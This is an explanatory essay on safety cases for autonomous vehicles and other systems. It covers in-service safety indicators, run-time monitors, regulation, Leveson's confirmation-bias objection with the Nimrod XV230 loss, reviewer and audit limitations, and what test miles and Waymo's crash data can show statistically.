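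When a measurement crosses its threshold, the engineers have to treat the breach as a defect in the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. Ratiu and colleagues want a root-cause analysis for every breach. In the meantime, the operator can restrict the vehicles in proportion to the added risk by lowering their speed, closing part of the operating area or, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. The final step is to revise whatever was wrong, which may be the system, the argument or the indicators.

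Software can do some of the revising. Habli gives a rule for an argument that assumes traffic density below a certain value. If the density reaches that value, the software removes the part of the argument that depends on the assumption. Another rule creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a claim drops too far. Deleting a branch is easier than working out what else must change. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns of a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case may require many others. An engineer who replaces the shuttle's 4 m/s² with a lower figure also has to check the speed limits, the sweeping schedule and the argument for the thermal camera, which relies on the same brakes.

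### The shuttle in October

Suppose the university begins service with the original safety case, which assumes braking of 4 m/s² and allows 25 km/h all year.

The operator can't learn much about grip from ordinary trips, because gentle braking doesn't show how hard a shuttle could have braked. A shuttle pulling up at a bus stop might slow at only 1 m/s². So before service each morning, an empty shuttle brakes fully to a stop from 25 km/h at several places on the route, and the operator records the lowest deceleration.

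| Deceleration on level ground | Stopping distance from 25 km/h | Distance to spare | What it means for the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 9.5 m | 5.5 m | The assumption holds |
| 3 m/s² | 11.5 m | 3.5 m | The assumption is false; the braking claim still holds |
| 2.1 m/s² | 15.0 m | None | The braking claim is at its limit |
| 2 m/s² | 15.5 m | −0.5 m | The braking claim is false |

The operator sets the alert at 3 m/s². If it were set at 4 m/s², damp roads and small measurement errors would trigger it constantly, and staff would learn to ignore it. At 2.1 m/s², it would trigger only after the margin was gone.

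One morning in early October, the shuttle brakes at only 2.8 m/s². It could still stop in about 12 m, so no pedestrian is in danger yet, but the assumption is false. The operator lowers the limit to 20 km/h that day. Engineers suspect worn brake pads, but when they repeat the test on a freshly swept stretch, they measure 4 m/s², so the cause is the fallen leaves. Two weeks later, rain has turned the leaves to slime and the test gives 2 m/s². At the old limit, the shuttle would now hit a pedestrian 15 m ahead, but at 20 km/h it stops in time.

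An indicator based only on collisions would have shown nothing during those two weeks, and probably nothing all autumn. Suppose the shuttle covers 100 km a day, the whole route stays slippery for six weeks, and someone steps out at a distance that calls for full braking once every 10,000 km on average. The chance of this happening at least once in those 4,200 km is about 34 per cent. In about two autumns out of three, the operator would reach December with no collisions on record, even though the safety case was false. Otherwise, the operator would first learn of the problem when the shuttle injured a pedestrian.

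The better indicator must still be measured in the right place. On the hill behind the library, gravity reduces the shuttle's deceleration by about 1 m/s², so the shuttle must be able to brake at roughly 3.1 m/s² on level ground to stop within 15 m from 25 km/h on the slope. If the operator tests only on level ground, an alert at 3 m/s² comes too late for the hill, so the hill needs a separate test and threshold.

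Operators may also be tempted to relax a threshold that keeps interrupting service. If the operator lowers the alert to 2.5 m/s² and nobody gets hurt, 2.3 will look reasonable the year after. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this gradual erosion "practical drift". They describe an aircraft that steers itself along a runway while taxiing. To get more aircraft through on clear, dry days, the operator might let each one stray slightly further from the centreline, or might wait longer before switching off a faulty controller. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows, but the risk rises above the level the regulator approved. An indicator can reveal drift only if the people under pressure to keep the service running can't change its threshold on their own.

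### When the system leaves its operating conditions

The morning brake test gives the operator information about the fleet, but it can't stop a shuttle that runs into fog at noon. That requires a run-time monitor, a device or program on the vehicle that checks whether conditions are still within the operational design domain and triggers a response if they aren't. Koopman and Kane distinguish such monitors from safety performance indicators. Some breaches of these indicators may also make a vehicle shut down, but others are visible only in the records of the whole fleet, long after the event.

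Denney and Pai's aircraft example shows how the response can be layered. The aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, and a neural network estimates its position from optical sensor data. It may drift from the centreline because the controller malfunctions or the markings are hard to see. Run-time monitoring, backup equipment and procedures for switching away from a failed controller or vision system are meant to prevent this. If the aircraft still exceeds its allowed distance from the centreline, emergency braking should stop it before it leaves the runway.

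In fog, the shuttle's monitor would compare visibility with the stated limit. The shuttle would slow down as visibility approached the limit. Below the limit, it would drive to the nearest safe place, stop, notify a remote operator and record the event. It should not set off again until the fog has lifted or somebody has confirmed that it can continue. The choice of safe place needs some thought, because stopping on a blind bend would create another hazard.

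Poor grip is more difficult than fog because the shuttle may detect it only when it brakes. A monitor that measures wheel slip during an emergency stop warns too late for that stop, but it can still help other shuttles if the first one reports the slip and they slow down before they reach the same corner.

Machine learning makes the boundary itself hard to observe. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, argues that the assumptions under which engineers train a neural network often fail in the open world, so the system has to check them while it runs. That requires measuring how much a camera image differs from the training images, a far less settled quantity than visibility in metres.

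Regulators are still working out what should happen after the vehicle stops. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, a British paper of September 2026 lists leaving the operational design domain as one reason for such a stop. The paper leaves open how to assess the risk of stopping, what the operator must do afterwards and whether the automated driving feature should then be deactivated.

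### UL 4600 and the legal duties

The third and current edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Chapter 16 deals entirely with metrics and indicators. Developers must include indicators in the safety case, collect data on breaches and use the data to improve the product. Elsewhere, the standard directs them to consider whether a software update requires new indicators, and strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what later happened.

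UL 4600 is a voluntary standard unless a law or contract refers to it, and it leaves many decisions to the developer. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that makers of autonomous vehicles don't have to address every item in it: "you only have to do the stuff that matters". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the author of the safety case is also responsible for defining what "safe" means. The same company may therefore choose the target, the indicators and the thresholds.

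Lawmakers have begun to make monitoring compulsory. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving. Its Japanese co-chair explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must monitor performance continuously so that others can assess how the vehicles do on real roads, UN News (2026) reports. According to Connected Automated Driving, the January draft also requires manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences". The regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early October. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of the notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

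European Union rules on fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approve them. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to arrange assessments of how authorised vehicles perform on the road. In 2025, ministers planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

Reporting duties of this kind may miss what the brake test found. When the shuttle braked at only 2.8 m/s², nothing happened that anyone would naturally call an occurrence. A regulator who wants to learn about broken assumptions before they cause harm has to ask specifically for reports of them.

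### Rare harms and unwatched assumptions

Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. Ten shuttles that each cover 100 km a day would need 274 years to drive that far, so a year without an incident is almost no evidence that the fleet meets its target. An incident in the first year would be informative, since a fleet that just met the target would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of one in that year. But it would not strictly refute the claim, because it might be the one incident that the safety case allows. Koopman and Kane advise looking for a trend across the fleet's history, but a small fleet would take a very long time to produce one.

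The usual reply is to measure failures that happen more often than injuries. Denney and Pai start from a target of at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations and divide it among the barriers meant to prevent overruns. An operator can then count, for example, how often the aircraft fails to switch off a faulty vision system, and learn that this barrier is weak without waiting for an overrun.

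The overall allowance for runway overruns needs to be divided carefully among operating conditions. In one illustration, a tenth of taxi operations take place in one set of conditions, and the indicator for those conditions allows one overrun in 100,000 operations. This uses up the entire allowance of one overrun per million taxi operations. If ten equally common sets of conditions each had the same indicator, the aircraft could overrun the runway ten times in a million operations without breaching any of them.

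A leading indicator also has to predict harm, and there is some evidence that a few do. The European Commission tested two on American recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs of its October 2026 paper. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. These are good results, but they concern moments of driving and don't show that a fleet with more close calls this year will have more crashes next year, or that driverless vehicles crash after the same warning signs as people do.

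An assumption that nobody wrote down has no indicator. The shuttle's operator measures brakes and detectors every day, but none of those measurements will change when a passenger's coat gets caught in the door. Ratiu and colleagues include this among eleven objections to their own approach. They suggest monitoring the indicators too. If a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator has given a warning, the set is incomplete and the engineers must add to it. This works, but the engineers learn that they need an indicator for the door only after the shuttle has dragged someone along the road.

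Habli is more hopeful. He says almost all theories of safety indicate that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information exists but is hard to find or analyse, or people give it low priority. The coat caught in the door fits this description fairly well. Before anyone gets hurt, a few passengers will probably have tugged a sleeve free and perhaps complained to an attendant. An operator who reads complaints could catch the hazard, although no threshold would have flagged it. Inquiries tend to find warnings of this kind, but they search backwards from the accident, while the attendant has to pick out the complaint about the door from hundreds about the timetable.

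### Who carries the risk while the data come in

An operator who expects to find errors in the safety case during service exposes pedestrians to a shuttle whose safety case probably contains errors. The pedestrians did not volunteer for this, and they gain less from the shuttle than its passengers do.

Part of the answer is that indicators can be measured before a shuttle carries passengers. UL 4600's definition includes measurements from design and testing, so the university could have run its brake tests for a year with an empty shuttle. Another part is staged deployment, in which the operator starts with one or two shuttles, an attendant on board and a 15 km/h limit, and raises the speed or adds vehicles only while the indicators stay within their thresholds.

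Starting with a small fleet limits the harm that an undiscovered error can do before someone corrects it. If engineers need two weeks to find the cause of a breach, ten shuttles cover 14,000 km in that time, while 1,000 shuttles cover 1.4 million km. Ratiu and colleagues therefore base the time allowed for a response on both the fleet size and the added risk.

Staging works less well if the early stages are too easy. Driving a shuttle around the campus at 15 km/h in June produces no evidence about how it handles leaves at 25 km/h, and its attendant may prevent incidents that would have exposed an error. The operator should therefore base each stage on the conditions the shuttle has already driven in, and run it through at least one full autumn before raising the limit to 25 km/h year-round.

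Little is known about how well any of this works in practice. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025), Buysse, Tloul and colleagues apply the idea to robots that work alongside people. They report that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce ten years after Denney, Pai and Habli proposed them. Ratiu and colleagues leave the validation of their monitoring scheme to future work.

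## The objection that safety cases confirm what their authors already believe

The shuttle's operator can measure its brakes every morning, but an engineer who is convinced that the brakes are good probably won't suggest it. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks that safety cases encourage such conviction. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather the team look for ways it is unsafe.

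### A team with a conclusion to defend

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objected that safety cases are open to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion they have already reached and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Critics of safety cases have cited her objection ever since.

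Suppose a brake test on a damp morning gives a deceleration of 3 m/s². An engineer who has to support the braking claim will point out that the shuttle still stops in time, and may add the test to the file as evidence. An engineer who has to work out how the shuttle could hit someone will wonder how much lower the figure could go. Both would report the test accurately, but only the second is likely to repeat it on wet leaves.

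Evidence of safety is also easy to collect, because even a dangerous system works nearly all the time and a team can truthfully report each success. The shuttle's file could contain records of 10,000 uneventful departures and no information about coats.

*All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blog post about one of Leveson's talks, reports that she is also sceptical of evaluating a system's safety once the design is finished. She wants engineers to write safety requirements early enough to design safety in. A door sensor that detects a trapped coat costs little to add at the drawing stage. Adding it after the university has bought ten shuttles and printed a timetable is expensive, which gives the team a reason to conclude that the existing door is adequate.

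On her last slide, Leveson wrote that hazard analysis by any method can help find problems but cannot prove that there are none. This part of the objection would hold even if every author were impartial. A safety case is therefore wrong to cite a hazard analysis as proof that its hazard list is complete.

Writing safety arguments also takes time away from other safety work. A document published by the US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

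Leveson's alternative is to require specific analyses. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a message to an email list on system safety, she argues that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't select what to show the regulator and can't leave out negative evidence. Her argument is convincing about selection but less so about judgement. People who carry out a required hazard analysis still have to decide how likely each hazard is and how much harm it could do, and the best-known failure of a safety case involved such decisions.

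### A hazard left open on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it started in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

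Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 that produced the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces his executive summary. He traced the danger to three design changes: a hot-air duct fitted by the manufacturer in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Military regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for aircraft like the Nimrod. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and he criticised all of them.

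| Organisation | Role | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this to its customer |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Managed the work and wrote the third phase | Delegated it to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully and rated the fatal fire hazard "Tolerable" |
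| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports |

The fire hazard from the duct was H73 in the safety case. BAE had left it both open and unclassified, so the percentages for those two categories may overlap, and adding them to get 70 could count some hazards twice.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Leveson describes a very similar problem. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The rupture was counter-evidence to the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and Haddon-Cave wrote that it should have been a "wake up call".

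When the review appeared, BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but Haddon-Cave notes that British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the Air Force's own inquiry.

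The Nimrod case is strong evidence that people skew an analysis towards the conclusion they expect. It is weaker evidence for replacing safety arguments with hazard analysis, because the hazard analysis was itself skewed. Someone had asked how the aircraft could be unsafe and had listed the duct as a hazard, but the engineers failed to assess it properly and officials put it in the wrong category. If the regulations had required a hazard analysis and no safety argument, the same people could have left the same entry open.

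Leveson's supporters can fairly reply that a team assigned to find dangers would have been less willing to hand over an unfinished list. That may be true, but there were other pressures. The military logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and Haddon-Cave describes airworthiness as a victim of the cuts and reorganisations that began in 1998.

Opponents of safety cases sometimes overstate the findings of Haddon-Cave's review. According to the document from the Senate committee, the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave did call the military's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", but he also concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

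He therefore wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he complained that safety cases were too long, obscurely worded, prepared with too little involvement from operators, and "shelf-ware". He had recommended shorter documents, written in-house and called "Risk Cases". The new name would have been an easy experiment with confirmation bias, since it directs writers' attention to danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (MAA, 2014), but the Military Aviation Authority, which it set up after the review, lists the new name among the four it rejected.

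### Gaps in systems that follow the rules

Prescriptive rules have a different weakness. A regulation may list the tests that a vehicle must pass while the original argument for why those tests are enough isn't written down anywhere. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby warns that a gap in such an implicit argument can go unrecognised. A regulator may then certify an unsafe system because the evidence satisfies the standard. For example, a rule that every shuttle must stop within 10 m on dry asphalt would be easy to enforce. The campus shuttle, which stops in 9.5 m, would pass, and no one would have to record that the road might be wet.

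Haddon-Cave also dislikes long rulebooks. In his 2013 speech, he warned that compliance can give people false comfort and make them focus on the process instead of the problem. The process that Leveson hopes will protect engineers from bias can also allow them to stop thinking about the problem.

The oil industry's experience supports the same conclusion. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson disputes the idea that Britain adopted safety cases offshore to make life easier for companies. According to Wilkinson, Lord Cullen concluded after the Piper Alpha inquiry that prescription alone could not have been enough. Safety cases were added to the existing regulatory tools and did not replace them all. Leveson would partly agree, at least about combining methods. In another message to the email list, Leveson pointed out that regulators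 have more options than checklists and objectives, and can usually use more than one.

Her complaint about timing is also weaker than it looks as a criticism of the method. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) rejects as false the premise that developers only ever write safety cases at the end. In the 1990s, researchers at York and at Adelard, a British consultancy, were already calling for developers to write the safety case along with the design. Developers may not do this in practice, and the Nimrod's design was already about 30 years old when its safety case was written.

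Developers can also combine a safety argument with a search for hazards. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani join the Goal Structuring Notation to System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method. The analyst takes each control command and works out when it could be hazardous. For the shuttle's command to pull away from a stop, the analysis might start like this.

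| How the command could be hazardous | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when it should | The shuttle blocks an ambulance |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The shuttle moves while a passenger is caught in the door |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The shuttle moves before a passenger has a firm hold |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The shuttle stops halfway across a junction |

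The second row brings the team close to identifying the trapped coat as a hazard, because the analysts must ask when moving off would hurt someone. This is a more useful question than whether the hazard list is complete. STPA also covers errors in a controller's model of the system and its surroundings. For example, the model may wrongly predict that the brakes will achieve 4 m/s² on wet leaves.

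The team can then put these hazards into the safety argument and show how each one is controlled. The argument adds an explicit reason why the controls are enough, which the hazard analysis lacks. But if the author claims that STPA has found every hazard, Leveson's point about proof applies to her own method too. An honest author would claim only that a specified group searched in a specified way and found these hazards. Hawkins accepts the criticisms by Leveson and Haddon-Cave, and responds to them by including a search for challenges in his 2025 method.

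### What two reviewers noticed

If authors tend to notice what supports their case, reviewers have to find what they missed. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, a small 2006 study by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, is one of the few to examine how well reviewers do this with real safety cases. The researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-experts could follow. Two members of the group read each argument separately and marked faulty reasoning, then compared notes and agreed on which comments described real fallacies.

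| Safety case | Flaws marked by reviewer A | Flaws marked by reviewer B | Flaws in the final list | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| A store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic management across all European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

(The last column follows from the others. Reviewer A's third flaw in the waste case turned out to be valid reasoning.)

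The argument about vertical distance has a typical flaw. Its claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training is valid rests on four statements, only one of which bears on validity. The others are statements that someone has specified various parts of the training, which would be just as true of a bad design.

The total of 29 flaws makes this safety case look worse than it was. Sixteen were of one type, the use of the wrong reasons, and all but one of these repeated the same inference. Counting that inference once reduces the total to 15. Repetition also explains part of the disagreement, because reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, while reviewer B marked them all. But each reviewer also marked two passages in this argument as ambiguous, and they did not mark the same two.

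In the airspace study, both reviewers noticed that the authors argued about each region separately without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Anyone can see this incomplete decomposition in the argument's structure without being an air traffic controller. Reviewer A also marked four irrelevant arguments that reviewer B did not.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and tagging some, then counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The same method gives a rough idea of how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the airspace study, A marked 10, B marked 8, and 4 were the same, so the estimated total is

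10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The two reviewers together found 14 of these, which leaves about six undiscovered. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers search independently. The true total is higher if both reviewers notice the same obvious flaws, and may be lower if they look for different kinds of flaw, as these two seem to have done. Either way, a developer who relies on a single reviewer should expect to miss much of what a second would find.

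Greenwell and colleagues studied the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and no expert judged whether any of the flaws they listed concealed a real danger. Two of the three safety cases were also preliminary. A fallacious argument can support a true claim, and the shuttle's braking argument fails on wet leaves even though it contains no fallacy. Reviewers of this kind can find poor reasons and missing steps, but the university needs somebody who knows the road to find a wrong figure for grip.

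Confirmation bias is especially hard to find by reading a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their list of fallacies because an author is very unlikely to state it explicitly. Their list does include ignoring available counter-evidence, but a reviewer can identify that fallacy only if they know of the counter-evidence. For example, a reviewer could not have learned from the wording of the Nimrod's safety case that a duct had ruptured in another aircraft.

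Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies, some with the list and some without. Such trials would show how many flaws a typical reviewer finds, which a sample of two people and three documents cannot.

### Thin evidence for safety cases and for their rivals

Well over a decade later, Habli and colleagues still listed the lack of controlled studies as one obstacle to knowing whether safety cases work. They concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three work at York, where much of the method comes from, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

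The largest earlier review, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods. The review relied on published literature and interviews, and Habli and colleagues note that the literature contained very little systematic empirical work. They consider reports of successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, little more than detailed anecdotes.

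Some writers on safety cases regard confirmation bias as a credible criticism. But they also point out that most other safety activities lack evidence that they work, because accidents are rare and companies won't pay to assure the same system twice. So it is more useful to ask whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money on something else, such as brake tests.

Habli and colleagues, for example, outline a study comparing three ways to justify aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that a conventional aviation standard requires. Researchers would measure how well engineers understand the ways software failures contribute to hazards, and count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest a clearer argument might make very little difference for a conventional wheel brake but reduce events for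 an aircraft that taxis by itself. These are hypotheses, and they admit the study would be expensive.

Leveson's central claim would be easier to test. A researcher could give two groups of engineers the same shuttle design, with ten planted dangers, and ask one group to argue that the shuttle is safe and the other to list the ways it could hurt someone. If the first group found three dangers and the second found seven, that would be good evidence for Leveson's claim. A third group could write a safety argument and then attack it, as most current methods recommend.

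For now, the evidence on this objection is mostly opinion. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, states that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. A contributor to the system safety email list who has experience of safety assessors disagrees in a message titled *Fwd: Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. He knows companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under a safety case regime and for civil aviation certification, and he sees no systematic bias in how assessors treat it. His observation is useful evidence about assessors, but it doesn't rule out bias in the people who write safety cases, since the same biased material would look equally good under both regimes.

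### Outside reviewers and a sample of the evidence

The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an outside reviewer, QinetiQ, so formal independence is not enough. A reviewer also needs time, relevant knowledge and permission to say no. Haddon-Cave likes to have a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room who asks difficult questions.

British regulators have since turned his findings into guidance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guidance for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case, and the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls. These lists help inspectors when they read a safety case.

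In April 2026, California issued rules that require makers of autonomous vehicles to produce safety cases. Such a requirement gives the regulator a document to question, which it would not have if a company kept its reasoning private. But *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the published criticisms the legal scholar Rena Steinzor's point that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them. The Nimrod's safety case was also compulsory. The effect of a requirement therefore depends a good deal on whether the regulator has people with the skill and time to assess an argument about machine learning.

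A developer can also pay for an audit. In 2026, the safety company Edge Case audited Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, and examined a sample of the evidence. Sampling is unavoidable when a safety case cites thousands of documents, but a sample is less likely to include rare flaws than common ones.

Suppose the shuttle's safety case cites 400 reports and an auditor picks 40 at random. If eight of the 400 are faulty, the auditor has a 57 per cent chance of picking at least one. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10 per cent. Widespread neglect is much easier to find. With 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards still open, a reader could have checked ten at random in an afternoon and had a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one open hazard, provided the reports marked them as open.

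| Flaw in the shuttle's safety case | Would an audit of sampled evidence find it? |
|---|---|
| Many hazards still open | Almost certainly |
| One brake report from the wrong software version | Only if it is in the sample |
| Only daytime tests for a service that runs at night | Yes, if the auditor compares the tests with the timetable |
| Brakes that achieve only 2 m/s² on wet leaves | Only if the auditor questions the assumption or asks for a test |
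| A coat caught in the door | Not from the file, but perhaps from riding the shuttle |

An audit can establish that documents exist, that the sampled ones support the claims they are meant to support, and that the developer follows its own procedures, but not that the vehicle is safe. An auditor who finds no fault in June also has no evidence about October, when there are leaves on the road and the engineers may have changed the software.

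The auditor's independence also matters. Edge Case assessed Aurora, whose chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. This doesn't show that the auditors were lenient, but an audit is supposed to persuade outsiders, and a favourable finding is less persuasive when they can't rule out that the relationship influenced it. If the university wants an audit of its shuttle, it could have the city choose the auditor, let the auditor choose the sample, and publish all the findings with the developer's replies.

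## How much test evidence can show about an autonomous system

An auditor can confirm that the shuttle's detector reports are genuine and still not know whether the engineers ran enough tests. Suppose they have now tested by night as well as by day, and the detector has found the pedestrian in all 3,000 encounters. A detector that occasionally fails could still have produced the same record.

### What a clean record rules out

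Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and it reaches 5 per cent when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper limit. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, if the true failure rate were any higher, there would have been at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. This does not mean that the rate is 95 per cent likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

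For the shuttle, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. With 200 encounters a day, a detector at this limit would miss a pedestrian every five days on average. The thermal camera may still trigger the brakes, so not every miss would cause an injury, but few universities would want to rely on that more than once a week. Showing that misses happen less than once a year would take about 219,000 encounters without a miss, or three years of service. For any rare failure, the record without failures has to be about three times as long as the interval between failures that the developer wants to claim.

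A single miss raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would need roughly 4,700 encounters to support the same limit of 0.1 per cent. They may prefer to fix the detector and carry on counting, but a strict assessor would make them start again from zero because the earlier encounters tested the old detector.

The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and representative. Suppose 30 volunteers walked in front of the shuttle 100 times, each wearing the same clothes every time. If the detector struggles with dark coats, the engineers have effectively run closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the limit is closer to 10 per cent than 0.1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for an assessor who doubts that one mile of driving is independent of the next. In its example, failures in a row require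 more additional testing than the same number scattered through the record.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That is almost 200 times the 1.4 million miles of testing that Google had cited in hearings before Congress.

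A fleet that has fatal crashes needs far more test miles than one that has none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses RAND's example, in which showing that driverless cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. A fleet that was exactly 20 per cent safer would have about 43 fatal events over that distance.

These calculations supported the argument that road testing alone could not establish safety before deployment. They are now mostly of historical interest for Waymo, the largest operator, because it has driven almost exactly the distance in question.

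### What Waymo's crash record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that human drivers leave 32 per cent of crashes with any injury unreported.

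| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

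(The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are Poisson limits for Waymo's counts and treat the human rate as exact.)

None of the intervals comes near zero. Injury crashes at junctions fell the most, from 404 expected to 15. Rear-end crashes fell much less, plausibly because better software can keep a car from hitting the one in front but has less influence over the driver behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often. The interval for the second figure includes no reduction.

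Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), so their study is also a check on Waymo's own figures. They read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). The judgements are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes and means very little.

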